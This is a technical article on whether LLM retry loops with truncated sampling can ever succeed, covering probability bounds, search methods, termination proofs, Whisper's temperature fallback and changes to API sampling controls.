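Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes commands to list files. The check rejects any response containing "rm", "chmod" or "/etc/passwd". The table shows some of the stages.

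| Runs of the model | Latest result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilities of the first token | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Check accepts "ls -la" and "ls" | 0.48 | 1 |
| 7 | Check accepts "echo ~" | 0.58 | 1 |
| 8 | Check rejects "rm -rf /home" | 0.58 | 0.91 |

BEAVER has found a response that passes the check once the lower bound rises above zero, which happens here after three runs. Proving that p is zero would require the upper bound to fall to zero, so the check would have to reject every response that has a positive probability.

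That rarely happens in practice. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five models' text was toxic, limiting responses to 32 tokens and allowing up to 2,500 runs of the model per prompt. The average gap between the bounds was still between 0.2 and 0.4. They prove that no method of this type can resolve all the responses above a given probability in fewer runs, so a better search order wouldn't solve the problem.

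A low upper bound is still useful. If it is 0.01, the loop needs at least 100 attempts on average, and the operator may decide that this is too many.

### Adapting BEAVER to a truncated sampler

BEAVER's published bounds apply to the model's original probabilities at a temperature of 1, so they can't be used directly for a retry loop with truncated decoding. In an appendix, Wadhwa and colleagues call the method "orthogonal" to the choice of decoding strategy, but they state in their list of limitations that it doesn't cover other decoding settings.

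In the toy example, the first token is "ls" with probability 0.60, "echo" with 0.15, "rm" with 0.12, "chmod" with 0.05 and "cat" with 0.05, and the response is empty with probability 0.03. With top-k = 2, the sampler can start only with "ls" or "echo", so a loop that needs a "cat" command could have a positive lower bound from BEAVER and still never succeed.

An upper bound on p calculated from the original probabilities can also be wrong after truncation. Under the original probabilities, p is at most 0.83, because responses that start with "rm" or "chmod" make up the other 0.17. Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes both commands and raises p to at least 0.91.

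An adapted version would use the deployed sampler's rescaled probabilities at every node. The proofs should carry over, because the probabilities of a node's branches still add up to that of the node, and probabilities still never increase along a branch. The proofs also assume that generation ends with probability one. Truncation can break this assumption by removing the end token, so the adapted version needs a length limit. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test such a version.

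An adaptation of BEAVER has to treat the tokens that BEAVER skips to save time differently from those that the deployed sampler excludes. In the experiments, BEAVER explored at most 500 tokens at each node and added the probability of the rest to the upper bound, since the sampler could still have chosen them. Tokens that the deployed sampler excludes have zero probability, so they add nothing to the bound.

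### Listing every response that the sampler can produce

A third search was designed for truncated samplers from the start. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, call it Distinct Leaf Enumeration:

1. The search writes a complete response by taking the most likely token at every step, and records the other kept tokens along the way.
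2. It finds the most probable branch that it hasn't explored and takes the alternative token there.
3. It completes the new response with the most likely tokens, records any further alternatives, and goes back to step 2.

If the search explores every branch, it lists every response in the sampler's support, so if the check rejects them all, p is zero. Exploring every branch can be practical when truncation is severe. Li and colleagues report that epsilon sampling with a high threshold left so few alternatives that the search could finish the whole tree before using up its budget of 32 responses. At less restrictive settings, the tree is often too large to finish.

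An incomplete search can still find a witness faster than random sampling, because the search doesn't repeat responses. Li and colleagues tested this kind of search on HumanEval with an epsilon threshold of 0.05. The table shows the share of tasks that each method solved at least once.

| Model | Responses | Random sampling | Distinct Leaf Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 32.9% | 38.4% |
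| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 88.4% | 87.2% |

The larger model's advantage had disappeared by eight responses. The search tries the most probable branches first, which doesn't help when the correct answer lies in an improbable one.

To prove that p is zero, the operator has to turn off one of the method's shortcuts. By default, the search abandons a new branch if ten consecutive tokens match an earlier response from the same branching point. Li and colleagues found that 86% to 88% of the abandoned branches would have reached the same final answer as the earlier response, but only 17% to 20% would have had exactly the same ending. The shortcut saves time in a search for a witness, but it omits responses from the complete list that the proof requires.

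The search also has to use the same truncation rule as the deployed sampler, including the fallback for when no token passes the threshold. It needs a length limit too, because its first response is greedy and may never end.

### Proving that p is zero

Top-k sampling can produce up to kᵀ different strings of T tokens. For k = 40 and T = 50, that is about 10⁸⁰, so no computer could list them. For k = 2 and T = 20, there are about a million, so testing all of them is manageable if each check is fast.

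Top-p and min-p often keep only one token at a step, and such steps don't increase the number of possible responses. If every possible response has exactly ten steps where two tokens are kept, and only one token is kept at every other step, the sampler can produce only 1,024 responses, even if each is thousands of tokens long. Counting the tokens kept at each step of a few sampled responses gives a rough idea of whether searching every possible response is realistic.

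A proof doesn't always need a complete list, because excluding one token rules out every response that continues from it. Suppose the entire response must be a JSON object, so it has to begin with an opening brace or white space. If the kept set for the first token contains only words such as "Here" and "Sure", no response can pass. One run of the model is enough to prove that p is zero, as long as the opening brace isn't close to the cutoff.

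The same method works further into a response if every acceptable answer begins with the same text. An operator can follow that text token by token until truncation removes a needed token, then check whether another tokenization of the text avoids that token. This is most useful for fixed formats. It is less useful for programs checked by a test suite, because the suite usually accepts programs with too many different openings.

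### Why no method works for every model

If responses have a length limit, there are finitely many, and a computer could in principle check them all. Without a limit, no method can determine for every model and prompt whether p is positive. This follows from a link between language models and Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer with unlimited memory.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the relevant theorems on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One is that transformer decoders with softmax attention, unbounded chain of thought and O(log n) precision can simulate any Turing machine. Unbounded chain of thought means the model can write as many tokens as it needs before answering. O(log n) precision means the number of digits in its calculations may grow with the logarithm of the length n.

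In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine for every such machine whether it will eventually stop. This is the halting problem. The theorem about transformers lets us turn it into a question about retry loops:

1. Take any Turing machine and build a transformer that simulates it.
2. Make the transformer write the end token only when the machine stops.
3. Use greedy decoding and a check that accepts any finished response.

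The value of p is one if the machine stops and zero if it runs forever. A program that could always tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

Deciding whether p is positive can require solving the halting problem even if every response ends with probability one. Suppose the sampler has a 10% chance of choosing the end token at each step and otherwise continues simulating a machine. If the check accepts only responses in which the simulated machine has stopped, p is positive exactly when that machine halts. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a related construction, in which the end token's probability doesn't shrink towards zero, so generation ends with probability one.

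These results depend on memory that can grow without limit. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows this with K-gram models, which predict each token from a few earlier ones. Greedy decoding that writes one token at a time can't simulate every Turing machine with such a model, because each step removes one token from memory and adds one, so the memory never grows. If the model can sometimes write two tokens in a step, it can simulate any Turing machine when K is at least 4.

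A real model calculates with fixed precision and has a fixed context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Its greedy output must eventually end or return to an earlier state and repeat forever, so a computer could in principle determine which happens. But there are far too many possible states for this to help in practice. A window of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contents.

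If p is positive, a program that tries every finite response in turn will eventually find a witness, provided it can calculate the probabilities accurately enough. If p is zero, the program will never find one and may search forever.

### Models that hide their probabilities

Teacher-forced scoring and all three searches need the model's next-token probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model can calculate them, but a hosted service may return only text. Even if a service reports some probabilities, the operator needs to know whether they were calculated before or after truncation.

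The simplest evidence from a hosted model is a successful response. If the service lets the operator supply the beginning of a response, the operator can also test a known answer one token at a time. The operator supplies the first part of the answer and requests single tokens until the answer's next token appears. If every token appears at least once, including the end token, each has a positive probability, so the whole answer does too.

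Testing each token of the answer separately, with the earlier tokens supplied, can take far fewer calls than sampling until the model produces the whole answer. If an answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, the model produces it about once in ten million attempts, while testing the tokens separately takes about 50 short calls on average. The test is valid only if the service treats the supplied text exactly as if the model had written it.

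An operator can also try to infer the hidden settings. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* by using prompts with many similarly likely answers, such as a request for a random adverb. If the model produces only 40 different first words however often it is asked, the sampler probably uses top-k = 40. If the 40 words are equally likely, seeing them all takes about 171 requests on average.

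Ippolito and colleagues tested the method on 100 systems for each of four models, with random values of k between 1 and 500. They used two prompts and kept sampling until both gave the same estimate and the rarest word had appeared at least twice. The average error ranged from 0.9 to 2.3 across the models.

Estimating top-p requires a prompt for which the probabilities are roughly known, such as one that ends just before the name of a month. If the service only produces the six most likely months, and those have a total probability of 0.8 in a comparable model, top-p is probably about 0.8. The estimate is less accurate when the comparison model's probabilities differ from the hidden model's.

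Comparing a prompt that calls for an adverb with one that calls for a month can also distinguish top-k from top-p. Top-k allows the same number of words after both prompts, whereas top-p usually allows more after the adverb prompt.

Ippolito and colleagues applied the method to versions of ChatGPT from December 2022 and January 2023, and four prompts gave top-p estimates of 0.74, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.86, with an average of 0.81. They couldn't confirm the figure, and it isn't evidence about current versions. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT to report the roll of a 20-sided die, and it returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. Truncation could explain the missing six, but the model may instead have given them low probabilities.

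Other features of a service can produce misleading results. Cached responses or a reused seed make random sampling look greedy. If a service sends requests to several models that all decode greedily, their varied answers can look like top-k sampling. A service may also use different settings for different users or prompts. Temperature doesn't interfere with estimates of k, but it makes top-p harder to estimate.

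Even a correct estimate of the settings doesn't show whether a particular answer is possible. An operator who knows that a service uses top-k = 40 still can't tell whether a required function name ranks 39th or 41st. An open-weight model from the same family might help, but its ranking could differ by more than two places.

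## Changing the prompt or the sampler between attempts

Many retry loops change something after a failure. They add the error message to the prompt, keep the whole conversation, raise the temperature or switch to another model. Each attempt then has its own success probability. Write pₙ for the probability that attempt n succeeds, given that all the earlier attempts failed. The chance that the loop is still failing after n attempts is

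P(the first n attempts all fail) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

This formula doesn't assume independence, because each factor is conditional on the earlier failures. The loop ends with probability one exactly when the product tends to zero as n grows. A positive pₙ at every attempt doesn't guarantee this.

| Success probability of attempt n | First 10 all fail | First 1,000 all fail | Never succeeds | Average attempts |
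|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻ⁿ | 28.9% | 28.9% | 28.9% | Infinite |
| 1/(n + 1) | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0% | Infinite |
| 0.1 | 34.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴% | 0% | 10 |

With pₙ = 2⁻ⁿ, the product is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, which levels off at about 0.289. Nearly 99% of the loops that ever succeed do so within five attempts. Later retries almost always fail, although their chance of success is never zero.

If pₙ = 1/(n + 1), the chance that the first n attempts all fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). This approaches zero as n grows, so the loop ends with probability one. But the average number of attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Reaching a 99% chance of success takes 99 attempts, and reaching 99.9% takes 999. In *Proving Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, Bournez and Garnier call termination positive only if the average length is also finite, so this loop does not qualify.

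### The general condition

If every pₙ is below one, the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… shrinks to zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1.

In a real loop, the success probabilities may depend on which errors occurred earlier, so they can differ between runs. Paul Lévy's conditional form of the Borel–Cantelli lemma covers this case. It uses the sum of the success probabilities of a run's attempts, each calculated from the full history before that attempt. The probability that this sum is infinite and the run still never succeeds is zero. A loop therefore ends with probability one if the sum would be infinite in every run that never succeeds.

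The easiest way to meet this condition is to find a fixed c > 0 such that every attempt succeeds with probability at least c, whatever happened before. The chance that n attempts all fail is then at most (1 − c)ⁿ, and the average number of attempts is at most 1/c, as in the constant-p case. If the bound holds only for every tenth attempt, the average is at most 10/c.

This argument compares a complicated loop with a simpler one that succeeds less often. Gregersen, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) developed a formal method for such comparisons in *Almost-Sure Termination by Guarded Refinement*. The user proposes a simple random process and proves that the program is at least as likely to terminate, so if the process terminates with probability one, the program does too. For a retry loop, someone still has to establish c, for instance by finding a witness whose probability stays above c for every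 prompt the loop can build.

### How a new prompt changes what is possible

Adding an error message to the prompt can give a successful output a nonzero probability. Suppose a check requires a field called "cust_nm", and the first token of that name ranks 400th. With top-k = 50, no attempt from the original prompt can succeed. If the retry prompt includes the error message "missing required field: cust_nm", the model may well rank that token first. The message "invalid output" would not help in this way because it doesn't contain the field name.

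Including a record of failed attempts in the prompt can also make a successful output impossible to sample. In Gumaan's experiments, small models became much more likely to repeat a failed action when the prompt described it. If a token that leads to the same failure rises to a probability of 0.97, top-p = 0.95 excludes every alternative, even one that was possible on the first attempt.

A growing history eventually leaves no room for an answer. For example, if the context window is 32,000 tokens, the prompt starts at 2,000, and the loop adds 1,500 after each failure, only 1,500 tokens are left for the response after 19 failures. None are left after 20, so p₂₁ is zero unless the software shortens the history.

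A retry loop that uses greedy decoding can cycle even when the prompt changes. Suppose the program keeps only the latest error message in the prompt. Message A leads the model to write code that produces message B, and message B leads it to write code that produces message A. If the computation is exact, the loop alternates between the two forever.

The 4/δ theorem assumes a fixed success rate, so it doesn't cover these loops. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that real performance often drifts. They suggest monitoring the observed success rate and, if it falls below about 0.3, resetting the context or adjusting the temperature.

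Resetting the context can limit the average number of attempts a loop needs. Suppose the original prompt has a success probability p₁ above zero and the loop deletes its history after every m attempts. The first attempt in each group of m uses only the original prompt, so the group succeeds with probability at least p₁, however harmful the accumulated history is. The average number of attempts is therefore at most m/p₁, which is 80 when p₁ = 0.05 and m = 4.

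### Loops with finitely many states

The state of a loop is everything that affects what happens next, including the prompt, the saved history, the model and the sampler settings. If a program keeps only the latest 8,000 tokens of history and chooses its settings from a fixed set, it has finitely many states, though the number may be enormous.

If a loop has finitely many states and the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time, it succeeds with probability one exactly when success is reachable from every state the loop can reach. A state is reachable if some sequence of moves, each with positive probability, leads to it.

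To prove this, suppose there are N states and success is reachable from each of them. The shortest route to success from any state then takes at most N moves. Let ε be the smallest probability among these routes, which is above zero because there are finitely many of them. In every N moves, the loop has at least a probability ε of succeeding, so the chance of failing throughout m such periods is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows. The average number of moves to success is at most N/ε. Conversely, if the loop can reach a state with no route to success, it has a positive chance of going there and failing forever.

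This result doesn't depend on the exact sizes of the positive probabilities. Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983), in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, proved a more general version for several concurrent processes that take turns in an order that need not be random. Their conditions can be checked by computer and depend only on which moves are possible. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) cites their work for the finite case, along with a lemma in a 2005 book by McIver and Morgan.

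A program can check a single loop by starting from the success state and working backwards, marking every state that has a move to a marked one. If it leaves any reachable state unmarked, the loop can fail forever.

### A loop with a trap

In this example, a coding agent can be in one of three states: Fresh, Stuck or Success. In the Fresh state, its history is harmless. In the Stuck state, its history makes the model repeat the same failed action, and truncation excludes every other action. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next state.

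| Current state | Next: Fresh | Next: Stuck | Next: Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Stuck | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Success | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent leaves the Fresh state either for Success or for Stuck, so it eventually succeeds with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. Reducing the chance of getting stuck from 0.1 to 0.001 would raise this to 99.7%.

The trap also explains why pₙ can fall even if the model and the task stay the same. The first attempt succeeds 30% of the time. Of the agents still running after ten attempts, about 98% are stuck, so their eleventh attempt succeeds 0.7% of the time.

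Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of returning from Stuck to Fresh at each attempt. Success is reachable from both states, so the agent succeeds with probability one, but it takes about 37 attempts on average. If the software instead clears the history after five attempts in the Stuck state, the average falls to five attempts.

Sometimes another program chooses what changes between attempts. For example, a router might send each attempt to either model A, which can never succeed on the task, or model B, which succeeds with probability 0.2. The loop never succeeds if the router always picks A, but it succeeds with probability one if the router always eventually returns to B. Hart and colleagues' theorem includes a requirement of this second kind, called fairness. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1985) also studies the worst-case probability of termination.

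### When the number of states has no limit

With infinitely many states, the sizes of the probabilities can decide the outcome. For example, a repair loop might start with five bugs, add or remove one on each attempt, and stop when none are left.

| Chance of removing a bug | Chance of adding a bug | Eventually reaches zero bugs | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | Infinite |
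| 0.4 | 0.6 | 13% | Infinite |

All three rows allow the same moves, and success is always reachable. But in the last row the number of bugs tends to grow, and most loops never recover. The middle row is the symmetric random walk, which Gregersen and colleagues use as their first example. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* attributes the walk's difficulty to its infinite average length.

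An operator can make the number of states finite by discarding the code and starting again from the original five bugs whenever the bug count reaches 20. The loop would then succeed with probability one in every row.

### Running some attempts without truncation

If truncation may have excluded every successful answer, a retry loop can turn it off for a share r of its attempts. If an attempt without truncation succeeds with probability p₀, the average success probability per attempt is at least r × p₀.

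The six-token example shows the cost. The table gives the average number of attempts when only one of the tokens leads to success.

| Token needed | Always top-k = 3 | One attempt in ten without truncation | Never truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| F | Never succeeds | 333 | 33 |

For F, the success probability is 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, which gives an average of about 333 attempts. For C, the untruncated attempts add only about a tenth of an attempt to the average, so they are a reasonable precaution when the operator doesn't know whether truncation has made a task impossible.

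The mixture guarantees a positive success probability only if p₀ is positive. Turning off truncation doesn't bring back answers that a grammar, length limit or output filter excludes. Even when p₀ is positive, it may be extremely small for a long response.

Turning truncation off at random for whole attempts is usually safer than doing so for individual tokens. If the sampler turned it off independently at one token in ten, a response with three excluded tokens could be about 1,000 times less likely than under untruncated sampling. If the sampler turned it off for one whole attempt in ten, the response would be only ten times less likely, however many excluded tokens it contained.

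### Other repairs

Raising the temperature can't change which tokens top-k keeps, but it can widen a top-p set if the software applies temperature first. Even then, top-p may exclude some tokens at every temperature. In a vocabulary of six tokens, for example, the five most likely always have a total probability of at least 5/6, so top-p = 0.8 always excludes the sixth. In a vocabulary of 50,000, top-p = 0.9 always excludes the 5,000 lowest-ranked tokens.

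Min-p has no such limit, because the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities approaches one as the temperature rises. In the six-token example, min-p = 0.1 keeps F once the temperature reaches about 1.22.

Increasing k or p is guaranteed to help only if the new setting keeps every token of at least one successful answer. Scoring a known answer shows how large k or p must be to keep all its tokens. For top-k, k must be at least the rank of the answer's lowest-ranked token. If the answer's tokens rank 1st, 7th and 62nd, k = 50 excludes the answer and k = 62 allows it. A somewhat larger k would allow for rounding.

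Completing a constraint, for example by adding a missing value to a schema, makes more answers valid but doesn't ensure that the sampler can select them. If the loop has its own reliable check, the loop could instead drop the constraint for some attempts and use the check to reject malformed output. The same formula applies, but p₀ is now the success probability without the constraint.

Another model may succeed where the original can't. If the original's success probability is zero and the other's is 0.2, alternating between them takes about ten attempts on average. But the operator needs evidence that the second model can do the task, since the two models may share a weakness. The second model's configuration file may also set more severe truncation.

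### Whisper's temperature fallback

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, has a retry loop that changes the sampler. Whisper transcribes long recordings in 30-second windows. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced it, the software first transcribes each window at temperature zero, using beam search with five beams. If the text fails either of two tests, the software tries again at 0.2, and it raises the temperature by another 0.2 after each further failure, up to 1.0.

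One test rejects text whose average log-probability per token is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. The other rejects text that gzip can compress by a factor of more than 2.4. Repetitive text compresses well, so this test catches output where the model is stuck repeating itself. Neither test compares the text with the recording, so fluent but wrong transcripts can pass.

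Above temperature zero, Whisper's released code turns off beam search and samples without top-k or top-p. The retries can therefore produce many texts that the first attempt couldn't, although the code still masks some tokens, such as timestamps that would run backwards. With the command-line defaults, it draws five samples at each temperature above zero and tests only the one with the highest average log-probability. This may make the retries partly ineffective, because repetitive text often has a high probability and could be chosen over a better sample.

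The code measures log-probability before applying the temperature, so a higher temperature doesn't relax that test. If beam search has already failed to find a sufficiently probable text, random sampling is unlikely to find one. The fallback is probably more useful against repetition.

Whisper also adds the previous transcript to the next window's prompt, which can spread a failure to later windows. The code drops the earlier text from the prompt if the last window needed a temperature above 0.5.

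Evidence that the fallback helps is mixed. In the paper's comparison, beam search had an average word error rate of 10.6% both with and without the fallback. The rates were also identical on each of the seven sets of recordings, so either the fallback made almost no difference or the table contains a mistake. OpenAI (2022) wrote in Whisper's model card that beam search and temperature changes reduce repetition, "but not perfectly".

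The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage, found a much larger effect when it turned off the fallback for one television broadcast. The output became the same on every run, but repeated text replaced more than half of the broadcast. This single test doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

A mistake in the code could also stop the retries too early. When an earlier version of Whisper classified a window as probably containing no speech, it accepted the result even if the text had failed the repetition test. OpenAI's *Bugfix* limited this exception to text that had failed the log-probability test.

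After the attempt at temperature 1.0, the code returns the last transcript whether or not it passed. The loop therefore always ends, but if every attempt failed, the person reading the transcript may not realise it.

In the hosted version, a developer who sets the temperature to 0 to get greedy decoding may get random sampling instead. According to *Create transcription*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, the permitted range is 0 to 1, and a setting of 0 makes the temperature rise automatically until the output meets certain thresholds.

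### Models that don't accept sampling settings

Changing the sampler is possible only if the service allows it, and Anthropic has gradually removed these controls. In its *Release Notes* for August 2025, Anthropic told developers that Claude Opus 4.1 would accept either temperature or top-p, but not both, and it applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models from many companies, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts temperature, top-p or top-k. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for that model.

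Routes differ in how they handle a request that still contains these settings. OpenRouter ignores them, so a loop that tries to raise the temperature there will keep sampling in the same way, even though its log records a different temperature each time.

Other services reject the request. Cursor confirmed in a support thread, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, that its editor was still sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 on Bedrock, Amazon's model service, which no longer accepted it. Retries can't succeed until someone removes the setting. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports the same error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k.

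A setting can also start to work without any change to the loop. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its reasoning effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, so a loop that raised it after each failure would have had no effect before then.

Operators who can't control the sampler can't guarantee that any attempts run without truncation, and can only change the prompt, the reasoning effort or the model. They could send some attempts to an open-weight model on their own server, where programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp let them turn off truncation.

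### Limits on attempts

A limit on attempts guarantees that the loop ends, provided that each attempt also has a length or time limit.

If each attempt succeeds with probability at least c, about 3/c attempts give at least a 95% chance of success. For the mixture with c = 0.003, that is about 1,000 attempts.

A greedy loop can sometimes stop much earlier. If its complete state occurs twice and the computation is exact, the loop will repeat everything that happened in between, so it can end or change its settings. With random sampling, a repeated state doesn't show that the loop is stuck, because the next attempt may still turn out differently.

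The limit on attempts also affects how many of them should run without truncation. Suppose a task needs token F and the loop may make 100 attempts. If ten of them run without truncation, the chance of success is about 26%. If 50 do, it is about 78%. Any positive share of untruncated attempts guarantees eventual success in a loop without a limit, but a loop that stops after 100 attempts may need a much larger share.
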